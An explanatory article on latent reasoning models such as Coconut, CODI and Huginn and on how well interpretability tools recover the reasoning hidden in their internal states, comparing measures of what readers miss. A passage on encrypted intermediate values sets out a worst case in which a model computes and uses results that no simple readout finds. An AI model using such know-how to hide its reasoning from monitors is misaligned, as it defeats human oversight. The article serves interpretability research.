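# Estimating how much latent reasoning current readout tools fail to recover

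## Latent reasoning and the tools used to read it

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Models solve harder problems more reliably when they first write out the intermediate steps, which researchers call a chain of thought. In latent reasoning, the model carries out the steps in its internal vectors instead and writes only the answer. This can save a good deal of computation, but it leaves no written steps for a person to check, so researchers use tools that try to recover the steps from the vectors. Nobody has yet established how much of the reasoning those tools miss.

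A small arithmetic problem shows what there is to recover. A team of 3 recruits 5 more members, and then each current member recruits 2 more people. How many people are on the team? The usual solution takes three steps: 3 + 5 = 8, then 8 × 2 = 16, then 8 + 16 = 24. The numbers 8 and 16 are intermediate values, which are results needed to reach the answer. Datasets of such problems usually include a reference sequence of steps for each problem, called the gold trace.

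### From tokens to latent states

The model first converts each token into a vector, its embedding. In the smallest version of GPT-2, the 2019 OpenAI model used in much of this research, the vector has 768 numbers. Each layer in turn adds an update that depends on the vector itself and on the vectors at earlier positions in the text. The vector at one layer and one position is a latent state. After the last layer, the model scores the vector against every token in its vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities and picks a token. That token's embedding becomes the input at the next position.

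Picking a token discards most of the information the final-layer vector could hold. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so each choice conveys at most about 16 bits, far less than the vector's 768 numbers can store. A latent reasoning model skips this choice and passes the vector back in as the next input, repeating this for several steps before it returns to words. A model that reasons in writing has to output the token "8" before it can go on to 8 × 2, whereas a latent reasoning model can continue with a vector that encodes 8, 8 together with partial work on 16, or something that corresponds to neither.

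### Coconut, CODI and Huginn

Most of the evidence on reading latent states comes from three designs, and they differ in ways that affect what a reader should expect to find. (A reader, here, is any tool that takes a latent state and returns a label, a word or a text.)

*Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduced Coconut ("chain of continuous thought"). A marker after the question switches the model into latent mode, where the final-layer state at each position becomes the input at the next, and a closing marker switches it back to text. Training proceeds in stages. For the team problem, the model first trains on the full written solution. In the next stage, two latent steps replace "3 + 5 = 8". Four then replace the first two equations, and in the final stage six replace all the written working before the answer.

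Coconut's training loss covers only the text that remains, so it does not require a latent state to encode the equation it replaced. Hao and colleagues stress that the objective rewards whatever helps to predict the later reasoning. If 8 can be read from a Coconut state, it was not an explicit training target. However, the model does not seem to learn useful latent steps unless it starts from written ones. On GSM8k, a set of grade-school maths word problems, GPT-2 reached 34.1% with the staged schedule and 14.4% without it, which is no better than answering directly.

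CODI, from Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *CODI*, gets its latent steps by distillation, a method in which one model learns to match another. Here a single set of weights plays both parts. As teacher, the model works from the question and the written steps. As student, it works from the question and six latent steps. Training minimises a weighted sum of three losses:

L = α L_teacher + β L_student + γ L_KD

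The first two losses measure errors in the text that the teacher and the student each have to produce. L_KD is the absolute difference between the teacher's and the student's vectors, averaged over all layers and taken only at the colon in "The answer is:". The student therefore has to reach roughly the same internal state as the teacher just before the answer, but no individual latent step has its own target. For GPT-2, the six steps and their two markers replaced about 25 written tokens per problem and cut the time from 0.17 to 0.062 seconds.

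CODI passes each final-layer vector through a small two-layer network before feeding it back into the model, so the vector that researchers usually decode differs from the one that the next step receives. Shen and colleagues also leave the last written step out of the training data, because the teacher could otherwise copy the result from it. Keeping that step in lowered GPT-2's accuracy from 43.7% to 31.7%. For the team problem, the training data would include the equations for 8 and 16 but not 8 + 16 = 24, so a readout tool that finds 8 and 16 in the latent steps but not 24 may well have missed nothing.

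Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, call Coconut and CODI "width-based", since both add positions to the sequence. Huginn adds depth instead. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, built it as a 3.5-billion-parameter model with eight distinct layers in three groups. Two opening layers P, the prelude, turn the input x into a vector e. Four middle layers R run in a loop. Two closing layers C, the coda, turn the result into next-token probabilities p:

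e = P(x)
s₀ = random noise
sᵢ = R(e, sᵢ₋₁), for i = 1, …, r
p = C(s_r)

With r = 32 loops, a token effectively passes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers. Each loop receives the input e again, which keeps the process stable and lets it settle to much the same state from any random start. The earliest states of two runs on the same question will still differ because the runs start from different noise.

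Huginn was trained on ordinary web text, code and mathematics, with a random number of loops at each training step and no written traces attached to the loop. Geiping and colleagues hope that this kind of model will capture reasoning that is hard to put into words, such as spatial thinking or physical intuition. Huginn's latent states did not replace a list of written steps, as Coconut's did, so nobody using a readout tool knows in advance which loop, if any, should hold the 8 in 3 + 5 = 8. In Coconut, one can at least guess that the first two latent steps relate to that calculation.

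All of these models are small. Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained Coconut and CODI on GPT-2 Small and a one-billion-parameter Llama model, and *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) extends both designs to a four-billion-parameter Qwen model.

### Logit lens, tuned lens, linear probe and activation patching

The cheapest reader is the logit lens. It takes a latent state h and applies the model's own output step to it:

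softmax(W_U norm(h))

Here norm rescales the vector as the model does before its output, W_U is the output matrix, with one set of weights per token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to 1. Any reader that returns scores over the model's own tokens is a vocabulary projection, and this is the simplest kind. This projection needs no training and no guess about what to look for. Applied to a latent step in the team problem, it might rank "8" first. In Coconut the final-layer vector is already normalised, so the formula simplifies to softmax(Wh). Hao and colleagues compute this distribution only for inspection, and the model never samples from it.

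At the last layer of an ordinary model, the logit lens gives exactly the model's prediction. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) explain in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that applying it at an earlier layer is equivalent to deleting all the layers in between. Each layer computes h_{ℓ+1} = h_ℓ + F_ℓ(h_ℓ), and the lens sets every remaining F to zero. This works only if earlier layers encode information the same way as the last one, which they often do not. For two of the model families they examined, BLOOM and OPT, the top result in more than half the layers was often just the input token. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens systematically favoured some tokens over others, by around 4 to 5 bits at most layers. Gibberish from the logit lens is therefore weak evidence that a state is empty. Even readable output is limited to single tokens, and no single token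 can represent an intermediate result such as "8, still to be doubled".

Belrose and colleagues propose the tuned lens as a repair. For each layer ℓ they fit a matrix A_ℓ and an offset b_ℓ that translate the state into the form the output step expects:

softmax(W_U norm(A_ℓ h + b_ℓ))

Fitting the lens minimizes the KL divergence between this distribution and the model's final prediction. KL divergence is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Because the target is the model's own output rather than a correct label, fitting does little to train the lens to work out answers that the model has not. In the paper's tests, the lens was less biased than the logit lens and came closer to the final prediction.

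The tuned lens does not apply straightforwardly to latent reasoning. At a latent position the model picks no token, and Hao and colleagues treat the next-token distribution there as undefined. One could still train the lens to match the distribution that the output matrix would give, but this training would not reward recovering information that the distribution leaves out, such as an 8 that the model is storing for the final addition while the top-ranked token is 16.

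A linear probe does not use the model's vocabulary. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) defines it for image classifiers as softmax(Wh + b), where h is a hidden state and W and b are trained on labelled examples while the model stays fixed. To probe for the first intermediate value, a researcher would collect states from thousands of problems like the one about the team, label each state with that value (8 for the team problem), fit the probe, and test it on new problems. Probes can also be regressions that predict a number. They can detect a value that the model stores in a direction unrelated to any word, which the logit lens would miss.

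Someone has to choose a probe's labels first, as a course page from the Bau Lab, an interpretability research group, notes. A probe for the first intermediate value doesn't recover anything else in the state. Alain and Bengio attached probes to a digit-recognition network before it had any training, and the probes' error still fell from 8% to 2% across layers of random weights. A good probe score can therefore reflect how easy the label is to predict from the input more than anything the model computed.

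Activation patching tests how a latent state affects the model's answer, but does not decode the state. The researcher replaces the state with one from another run and observes how the answer changes. In *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, for example, Liang and Pan (2026) copy states from a run with the correct input into a run with a corrupted one and count how often the right answer returns. In the team problem, if a second run starts with 4 members, the intermediate values become 9 and 18, and the answer becomes 27. Suppose a researcher copies only the state that seems to hold the second value from this run into the original, so that 18 replaces 16. If the model uses that state for the final addition and still gets its 8 from elsewhere, the answer should change from 24 to 26. That result would be hard to explain as damage to the model's computation, because damage might have produced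 any number.

Patching replaces the whole vector, so it can show that something in the state affected the answer, but not what. If the answer doesn't change, that may only mean that the model had a second copy of the value or recomputed it from the question.

### Present, readable, used

These tools answer different questions, and it is easy to take an answer to one for an answer to another.

The weakest of these criteria is whether a state contains the information. The data processing inequality, a basic result in information theory, shows that processing steps can lose information about their input but cannot add any. Because 8 follows from 3 and 5, any state that still contains 3 and 5 also contains 8 in this sense, even if the model has not begun to add. Alain and Bengio compare a photograph of a lion with a printout of the image file's raw code. The printout holds more information, but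 only the photograph is useful to someone facing the lion.

Whether information in a latent state is readable depends on the tool used to read it, so a claim that a state is unreadable is incomplete unless it specifies the tool. In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) decoded the same Huginn state in two ways on arithmetic questions. The logit lens returned words such as "friendships" and "impulse", while the coda lens, which uses Huginn's own final layers, returned digits.

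Patching can test whether the model uses the information to produce its answer. Liang and Pan trained a small CODI model on chains of modular arithmetic and could decode an intermediate value at all six latent steps, but patching restored the right answer only at the start of the latent phase and in its first steps. The team problem could produce a similar gap between what can be decoded and what affects the answer, because it has a shortcut. Each of the 8 members accounts for three people, themselves and two recruits, so the model can calculate 8 × 3 = 24 without using 16. A logit lens might still show 16 in a model that took the shortcut, but patching in 18 would leave the answer at 24.

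Content that a model uses but no available reader recovers is worrying. The unread share is the part of the task-relevant content in latent states that a specified reader fails to recover, according to a specified measure. No study has measured a general figure for it, and existing figures apply to particular experiments. For instance, Dilgren and Wiegreffe used vocabulary projections to decode gold traces for up to 65–93% of correctly answered problems, testing Coconut and CODI with two small base models and one arithmetic dataset. Because these percentages count problems, subtracting them from 100% does not give the share of a state's content that went unread.

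## What the missing share is a share of: variance, bits or effect on the answer

To say that a readout tool misses 30% of the reasoning in a set of latent states, we have to define the total. It could be the variation among the states, the information they hold about an intermediate value, or their effect on the answer. The choice can change the estimate greatly, because a tool can account for 99% of the variation in the states and still recover nothing about the value that the model uses next.

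Some common measures have no total from which to calculate a missing share. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026), for instance, compares latent steps with the hidden states of a model that writes its reasoning out. It uses three measures: cosine similarity, the probability that the model's output step gives to the tokens of the written step, and centered kernel alignment, which scores how similarly two sets of vectors arrange the same examples. High scores are evidence that latent and written steps resemble each other, but these scales don't measure amounts of content, so a score of 0.7 does not mean that 30% of the content is missing.

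### Variance explained

Some readers return enough to rebuild an approximate copy of the latent state. One can then ask how much of the variation among the states the copies reproduce:

FVE = 1 − Σₙ‖hₙ − ĥₙ‖² / Σₙ‖hₙ − μ‖²

Here hₙ is the latent state for example n, ĥₙ is its reconstruction, and μ is the mean of all the states. The fraction of variance explained (FVE) is 1 when every reconstruction is exact and 0 when the reader always returns the mean.

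In a simple example, latent states have two coordinates. The first, x, is unrelated to the task and follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 99. The second, z, is the intermediate value, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability and so has variance 1. A reader that returns only x explains 99% of the variance but gives no information about the intermediate value. Returning only z explains 1% of the variance but recovers the intermediate value every time.

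Real networks are less extreme, but variance is an unreliable guide to importance in them too. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) studied features that networks had to output, so all of them played equivalent roles once computed. The features still accounted for different amounts of variance, depending on their complexity, when the network learned them, and other factors.

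The variance figure also depends on the averaging method. The formula above adds up the errors over all examples before dividing. Heimersheim, an interpretability researcher, pointed out in a forum post that SAELens and SAEBench, two software packages for sparse autoencoders (a kind of reconstruction tool), instead calculated a ratio for each example and averaged the ratios. This gives more weight to states close to the mean. A third method calculates a ratio for each dimension and averages those. For the reader that returns only x, the three methods give 99%, about 88% and 50%. The per-example figure is lower than the first because when x is close to 0, z accounts for most of the state's distance from the mean. The per-dimension figure is the average of 100% for x and 0% for z. Published variance figures for word-linked directions or text decoders are hard to compare unless each study gives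 its formula.

A readout tool may explain most of the variance in a model's states while recovering only a few bits about each one. In a quick experiment that he did not vet to the standard of a paper, Heimersheim grouped 512-dimensional states from one layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model, into 4,096 clusters and replaced each state with the centre of its cluster. The centres explained 72% of the variance (corrected from 80%), although a cluster's number conveys at most 12 bits.

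### Usable information

Measuring in bits avoids this dependence on scale. If an intermediate value is equally likely to be any of eight numbers, there are 3 bits of uncertainty about it. A state that narrows the options to two leaves 1 bit of uncertainty, so it provides 2 bits of information. The size of the part of the vector that encodes the value doesn't affect this result.

Shannon's mutual information, the standard measure, assumes that the guesser can perform any calculation on the state, however long it takes. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, limit the guesser to a stated family of prediction methods V, such as all linear probes. For a latent state h and an intermediate value Z, the usable information is

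I_V(h → Z) = H_V(Z) − H_V(Z | h)

H_V(Z | h) is the lowest average of −log₂ p that any method in V can achieve over many problems, where p is the probability the method assigns to the correct value after receiving the state. H_V(Z) is the same quantity for methods that do not receive the state and can only learn how common each value is. In practice, a researcher trains a probe on one set of problems, measures its average −log₂ p on another, and subtracts that from the average for guessing without the state.

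The choice of V can decide the result. Suppose a state holds two independent random bits, a and b, each coded as +1 or −1, and the intermediate value is their XOR, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. A linear probe uses a weighted sum of a and b. Neither bit alone carries any information about whether the two differ, and the probe does best, measured in bits, by setting both weights to zero and giving each outcome a probability of 1/2, so it recovers 0 bits. A quadratic probe can also use the product ab, which is −1 exactly when the bits differ, so it recovers the full bit. A linear classifier can still get three of the four combinations right, so a study could report 75% accuracy where the measure in bits gives 0. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the more general point that a representation that encodes something in a highly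 nonlinear form may hold a lot of information in total but little that a given family can use.

Variance explained is a special case of usable information. Xu and colleagues show that if V contains only linear predictions with normally distributed errors of a fixed size, the usable information about a vector equals the fraction of its variance explained multiplied by its total variance. So the gap between 99% and 0 bits in the two-coordinate example comes mainly from the choice of target. Variance explained measures information about the whole vector, most of which may be irrelevant, while the measure in bits covers only a value the researcher picked.

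Having to pick a value is also this measure's main weakness, because it leaves out whatever else the state holds. An alternative is to use the state's entire capacity as the total. *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026), for example, compares written and latent reasoning by the bandwidth of the channel between steps. But capacity is only an upper limit, and nobody knows how much of it a model fills with anything relevant to the task. In GPT-2, 768 numbers stored at 16 bits each could hold 12,288 bits, so a readout tool that recovered 16 bits, about one token's worth, would appear to miss 99.9%.

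Usable information is also an average over problems. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes a version for single cases, which can be negative. If the correct value occurs in 1/8 of all problems and a probe gives it a probability of 1/16 on one problem, the probe scores −1 bit on that problem. A probe can have a good average and still be misleading on some problems.

### Effect on the answer

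A researcher can also ask how much of a state's influence on the answer the reader captures. This takes three measurements of the model's accuracy: one with the original state in place, one with the state ablated (replaced with something uninformative, such as the average state), and one with a state rebuilt from the reader's output. The share of the effect recovered is then

E = (A_reader − A_ablated) / (A_original − A_ablated)

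If a model answers 40% of problems correctly with the original state, 15% with the average state and 30% with the rebuilt state, the readout tool recovers (30 − 15) / (40 − 15) = 60% of the effect. This ratio is convenient for comparison with variance and bits, but it is not an established measure.

Suppose that the later layers of a model use z in the two-coordinate states and ignore x. The measures then rate the two readers as follows:

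| Measure | Reader that returns only x | Reader that returns only z |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 99% | 1% |
| Bits recovered about the intermediate value | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Effect on the answer recovered | 0% | 100% |

Effect seems closest to what a person checking the model's reasoning would care about. Heimersheim suggests that a model's loss with the reconstructed states in place matters more than how closely they match the originals. But the ratio is unstable if the model has a second copy of the value elsewhere, because ablating the state then barely lowers accuracy and the denominator is close to zero. The result also depends on what replaces the ablated state. An all-zero vector might disrupt the model more than an average state would, which would lower A_ablated and make the same reader look better. And many readers don't return a state that can be put back into the model.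 A probe that outputs "8" needs a rule for turning 8 into a vector, such as averaging the states from other problems in which the value was 8, and a poor score could come from that rule.

### Is there a share that does not depend on the reader?

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, give a strong argument that the total amount of information a state contains about an intermediate value would be no use as a baseline. A fixed total would be more satisfying, because every readout tool's result could be expressed as a share of it.

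They were studying grammatical properties in BERT, an early language model, but the argument carries over to arithmetic. Suppose that every prompt S produces a different latent state h. Then a lookup table could in principle convert each state back into its prompt. Processing cannot add information, so

I(S; Z) ≥ I(h; Z) ≥ I(S; Z)

The left-hand inequality holds because the model computes h from S, and the right-hand one holds because the table recovers S from h. All the quantities are therefore equal, so any state that preserves the team problem's prompt contains complete information about 8, 16 and 24.

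Pimentel and colleagues had to assume that different inputs produce different states. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, have since proved it for standard decoder-only transformers, the family that includes GPT-2. If a model starts from random weights and trains in the usual way, the probability that two different prompts lead to exactly the same last-token state is zero. They found no such pair in billions of comparisons on six models. Rounding to low precision can break the guarantee. Because the proof concerns prompts made of tokens, it applies most directly to the state that begins Coconut's latent phase, and less clearly to later latent steps, whose inputs are vectors. According to *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026), calculating the prompt efficiently remains difficult.

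SIPIT, an algorithm from Nikolaou and colleagues, efficiently recovers a prompt from the states at every position in one layer. It works one token at a time, trying candidates until one reproduces the observed state. This would be useless for reading reasoning, because the researcher already has the prompt. Yet running the model again on the recovered prompt would reproduce the original states, so SIPIT would explain 100% of the variance and recover 100% of the effect on the answer. A method can therefore score perfectly on both measures without revealing anything about the intermediate steps.

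A powerful probe can also compute an answer itself instead of reading it from the model. Hewitt and Liang (2019) observe in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if a representation loses no information about its input, a sufficiently expressive probe with enough training data can learn any task from it. A probe that returns 8 might have read an 8, or it might have read 3 and 5 and added them. Using only linear probes doesn't rule this out, because addition is a weighted sum. If a state stores 3 along one direction and 5 along another, a linear regression can return 8 even though the model has not added them.

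Pimentel and colleagues accept this consequence and see no difference between a probe learning the task and a state encoding the answer. They argue that researchers should always use the best probe they can train, because any probe gives only a lower bound on the mutual information. On their view, researchers would learn something about language from a perfect probe, but nothing about the representation.

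Their own experiments fell short of that ideal. In theory, BERT's state for a word contains at least as much information about its part of speech as an embedding of the word on its own. But when they trained deep neural networks as probes in eleven languages, the estimate for BERT was higher than that for fastText, a set of such embeddings, in only five. In Turkish, BERT's estimate was 0.13 bits lower. The probes had evidently not extracted everything, so the estimates depended on the probe even though the quantity being estimated is supposed not to. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) calls the exact quantity intractable.

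The argument works against using Shannon information as the total, but it doesn't show that reading latent states is pointless. Under that total, a reader would be counted as missing the 8 even in a state where the model had only copied the question. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) compares an encrypted document with its decrypted version. Both carry the same Shannon information about the document's topic, but the decrypted version is more useful because its recipient doesn't have to do the work of decrypting it. A language model can do similar work when it turns 3 and 5 into a readable 8. Unlike Shannon information, usable information can increase through computation, so it reflects this difference. Pimentel and colleagues themselves end by asking for a more rigorous account of how easy information is to extract.

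### Separating the state from the probe

Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. They trained probes to predict parts of speech from the states of ELMo, an early language model. They then gave each word a random tag, so that "dog" might count as an adverb wherever it appeared, and trained the same kinds of probe on those tags. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The larger probe's high accuracy on the real tags is weaker evidence about ELMo, because that probe could learn nearly any labelling of the words.

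*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still presents selectivity as a check on probe accuracy, and researchers have started to adapt it to reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes on reasoning states from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B to predict whether patching in a state would recover the answer. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a successful state above a failed one. All 50 real probes in the main analysis scored higher than their controls, by an average of 0.284 for Llama and 0.263 for Qwen, which shows that they had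 detected more than position.

For numerical values, *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) measures error reduction as 1 − (error on the real task / error on a control with shuffled targets). If a probe misses the intermediate value by 1 on average and its control misses by 5, the error reduction is 80%. The other 20% is a share of the control's error, not of anything in the state.

Control tasks have drawn several objections. Pimentel and colleagues see no reason to penalise probes for memorising, because they consider memorisation part of knowing a language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on random labels must come from the probe alone. The paper's method scored 74% on random tags, which would make it the least selective of the probes compared, but the paper's other tests suggested otherwise.

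Arithmetic makes a probe's selectivity harder to interpret. The obvious control for the team problem would give every pair of numbers a random label, so that 3 and 5 might map to 2, and 3 and 6 to 11. A linear probe can't learn a random table, but it can compute a sum, so it would look highly selective even if the probe, rather than the model, had done the addition.

Another approach is to measure how hard the probe is to learn. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, imagine that Alice has both the states and their labels, that Bob has only the states, and that Alice must send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. She sends the first t₁ labels without using the states. Alice and Bob then train identical probes on those examples, and Alice uses the probe's predictions to compress the next block of labels. They retrain on everything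 sent so far and repeat. The total length of this "online" code is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ p_i(labels in block i + 1 | their states)

where K is the number of possible labels and p_i is the probe after i rounds of training. If the labels follow from the states in a simple way, the probe learns the pattern from few examples and the code is short. On ELMo's first layer, a probe with two hidden layers scored 97.5% on real tags and 91.9% on random ones, which looks like a modest gap. The codes took 96 and 515 kilobits. A second method, which charges directly for the information in the probe's weights, gave 85 and 470.

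Description length measures how accessible a value is better than accuracy does, but it doesn't show whether the model or the probe computed the value. For example, addition is a simple rule, so the code for 8 could be short whether the model's state holds 8 or only 3 and 5.

Conditional probing deals with this by bringing the question into the comparison. Hewitt and colleagues train one probe on a baseline B and another on B together with the state. The difference estimates

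I_V(h → Z | B) = H_V(Z | B) − H_V(Z | B, h)

If B consists of embeddings of the numbers in the prompt, conditional probing credits the state only with what a probe in V could not already work out from those embeddings. In a set of problems like the one about the team, with different numbers each time, a linear probe may be able to add the first two numbers, so the state would get little credit for 8. But a linear probe can't in general calculate (3 + 5) × 2, because that involves multiplying quantities that vary. A state that makes 16 linearly readable would therefore get credit, and it seems fair to say that the model did that calculation. The drawback is that conditional probing with linear probes hardly registers 8 even if the model does calculate and store it.

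Conditional probing differs from subtracting the baseline's score from the state's, because a state may lack something that the baseline has. Hewitt and colleagues found that subtraction gave ELMo's first and second contextual layers 0.20 and 0.16 bits about part of speech beyond what word embeddings provide. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20, so half of the apparent drop between layers came from losing information that the embeddings could supply anyway. In latent reasoning, similarly, a late latent step might discard 3 and 5 once the model has used them, and subtraction would lower that step's score as a result.

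None of these methods gives a total that is independent of the readout tool. Hewitt and colleagues treat the choice of V, the family of allowed probes, as a hypothesis about how the model encodes information. On that view, if linear probes recover 40% of a value's bits, that figure partly reflects how linearly the model encodes the value.

### Comparing a reader with a better one

Without a fixed total, one can still compare a reader with a more capable one. Let W be a family of probes that includes everything in V and more, such as small neural networks where V is the linear probes. Then

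unread share ≥ 1 − I_V(h → Z) / I_W(h → Z)

Xu and colleagues define the two quantities but not this ratio, which combines their terms for the present question. The ratio relies on their proof that adding methods to a family can't raise its lowest prediction error. That proof covers each entropy term separately, but usable information is the difference between two such terms. The ratio therefore also requires V and W to predict equally well without the state, which they do if both can learn how often each value occurs.

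Suppose a linear probe recovers 1.2 bits of a 3-bit value and a small network recovers 2.4. The linear probe then misses at least 50% of the recoverable information. If a larger network later recovers all 3 bits, the figure rises to 60%. Comparing the probe with a more capable network can raise this estimate but not lower it.

A low figure is much less informative, because W may miss the same things as V. In the XOR example, comparison with a quadratic probe shows that the linear probe misses everything. But if we add a third random bit and set the intermediate value to 1 when an odd number of the three are −1, both probes recover 0 bits and the ratio is undefined, although a cubic probe could recover the full bit.

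The bound also applies only to the true quantities, not their estimates. A badly trained linear probe understates I_V and exaggerates the share it misses, while a badly trained network makes that share look too small. Xu and colleagues derive limits on the estimation error, which typically shrink in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of examples but are looser for more complex families, so W will tend to need more data than V.

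A deeper problem is that W might do computation that the model hasn't done. If a neural-network probe finds 3, 5 and 2 in a state and calculates 16 itself, the ratio counts that arithmetic as reasoning the linear probe failed to read. The result is still a lower bound on missed information, but not on missed reasoning. Conditioning both terms on the prompt, as in conditional probing, would remove what each family can work out from the question, but it would also remove the guarantee. A richer family gets more from the prompt alone, so it may have less left to gain from the state. If W can solve the whole problem from B, its conditional information is zero, even if V's is positive.

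Could any decoder show that nothing is left? An identity in *What Makes a Latent Thought Valid?* (2026) helps to show what this would take. If R is the output that a reader calculates from the state h, then for any target Y,

I(h; Y) = I(R; Y) + I(h; Y | R)

The last term is the information that the reader left out. Showing that it is zero would require ruling out every possible way of learning more about Y from the state. A second decoder can prove that the reader left something out by recovering it, but if it recovers nothing, a third decoder might still succeed.

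Values that researchers can name are an exception. If a value has 3 bits of uncertainty and a probe recovers all 3, nothing about that value is left to find. But the probe's success doesn't rule out other content in the state that nobody has thought to label.

*Representation biases* (2025) presents homomorphic encryption, a technique for calculating with encrypted numbers without decrypting them, as a worst case for readout tools. Each step produces an encrypted version of the correct intermediate result, so a model that worked this way could calculate and use both 8 and 16 without a simple readout tool finding either. The paper does not present this as something models are known to do. Homomorphic encryption is generally too slow for many practical uses, and the paper suggests that such inefficiencies may push trained networks towards simpler formats.

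## The case that most latent reasoning can be read

Encrypted intermediate values are a worst case. In the latent reasoning models that researchers have examined most closely, the values are often easy to find. Dilgren and Wiegreffe see little cause for concern in current models. They think Coconut and CODI solve arithmetic problems much as a model that writes out its steps does. In their view, training has compressed the written steps without replacing them with something harder to understand, so a simple readout tool can recover them.

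All four of their models, Coconut and CODI on GPT-2 Small and on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, use six latent steps.

### Whether the models need their latent steps

If a model would have given the same answer without a latent step, decoding that step reveals little about how the model reached its answer. Dilgren and Wiegreffe therefore began by ending the latent phase early. They inserted the closing marker after zero to five steps and compared each answer with the one the model gives after all six. In one problem, someone collects 5 pails of water every morning and 6 every afternoon, and each pail holds 5 litres. The model answered 85 after zero or one step, 55 (the correct number of litres) after two, 165 after three, and 55 again after four or more.

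They ran this test on GSM8k-Aug, an enlarged version of GSM8k whose reference reasoning traces contain only equations, and on two sets of logic puzzles, PrOntoQA and ProsQA. The puzzles list made-up facts such as "every lorpus is a wumpus" and ask which category something belongs to. On the puzzles, the latent reasoning models needed at most 4% of their latent steps, on average, to reach a stable answer, and in most cases less than 1%. Models that write out their reasoning needed 47% to 98% of their steps.

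This was a surprise, because Coconut on GPT-2 scores 98.0% on ProsQA, against 74.2% for a model that writes out its steps. Hao and colleagues had suggested that such results arise because the latent steps explore several branches of the puzzle at once. To find the source of the advantage, Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained additional models that can answer directly, after written steps or after latent steps. On both sets of puzzles, these Coconut models did exactly as well with direct answers as with latent reasoning, and the CODI models differed by at most 0.4 points. The advantage therefore probably comes from the training data and schedule. A model can also solve every PrOntoQA problem with a shortcut, by repeatedly moving to the category with the most subcategories, which it can find by counting how often each name appears.

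The latent steps do matter on GSM8k-Aug, where Coconut needed 69% of them on GPT-2 and 23% on Llama, and CODI needed 54% and 38%, respectively. Dilgren and Wiegreffe decoded latent states only on this dataset, because decoding a state the model doesn't need shows little about its reasoning.

However, only one of the four extra models, CODI on GPT-2, did clearly better with latent steps (33.7%) than with direct answers (27.8%). Coconut on GPT-2 scored 22.1% with latent steps and 22.4% with direct answers. The researchers decoded the states of other models, but these results raise the possibility that much of the arithmetic happens while the model processes the question, before the first latent step.

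### Searching backwards from the answer

The main experiment checks whether a known gold trace appears in the latent states. In one of its test problems, Carmen takes 10 minutes to finish a crossword and 5 to finish a sudoku, and the task is to find how long she spends solving 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus. The gold trace is 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40, 30 + 40 = 70.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe apply the logit lens at seven positions, the marker that opens the latent phase and the six latent steps, and keep the ten highest-ranked tokens at each. For Coconut on GPT-2, the top three were:

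| Rank | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (marker) | 30 | (marker) | (marker) | 40 | (marker) | 70 |
| 2 | 3 | 30 | . | 5 | 40 | 30 | 70 |
| 3 | 10 | 20 | whereas | 8 | 44 | (marker) | 74 |

Some numbers appear twice because GPT-2 has separate tokens for a number with and without a space in front of it.

The search starts from the answer, 70, and looks for 30 and 40 at earlier positions, finding 40 at position 4 and 30 at position 1. It then looks for the numbers that produce each one, which must appear earlier than their result. The 5 and 8 that make 40 are both at position 3, and the 3 and 10 that make 30 are both at position 0. The search succeeds because every number is present in a workable order, and it would have failed if any number had been missing.

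A looser version lets the search take numbers straight from the question. For Carmen's problem, it then has to find only 30 and 40 in the latent states. Dilgren and Wiegreffe also added alternative solutions from another dataset, which gave each problem between 1 and 10 gold traces, with a median of 5. The success rates on correctly answered problems for the two GPT-2 models were:

| Traces accepted | Numbers taken from the question? | Coconut | CODI |
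|---|---|---|---|
| Original only | No | 54% | 5% |
| Any known trace | No | 65% | 8% |
| Original only | Yes | 85% | 61% |
| Any known trace | Yes | 93% | 71% |

The two Llama models are more like CODI on GPT-2 than like Coconut. For the Llama models and CODI on GPT-2, the search finds a trace for 65% to 71% of correct answers when it can use the question's numbers, but only 8% to 17% when it can't. These models seem to store intermediate results but not the numbers used to compute them. Later positions can attend to the question, so a model has no obvious need to store 10 and 3 in its latent states as well, and their absence doesn't necessarily mean that the readout missed anything.

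However, the test is much easier when the search can use the question's numbers. Nearly half of the problems that Coconut on GPT-2 answers correctly have two steps, and therefore only one intermediate value. For those, recovering the "full trace" can mean finding one number among the top ten at some position.

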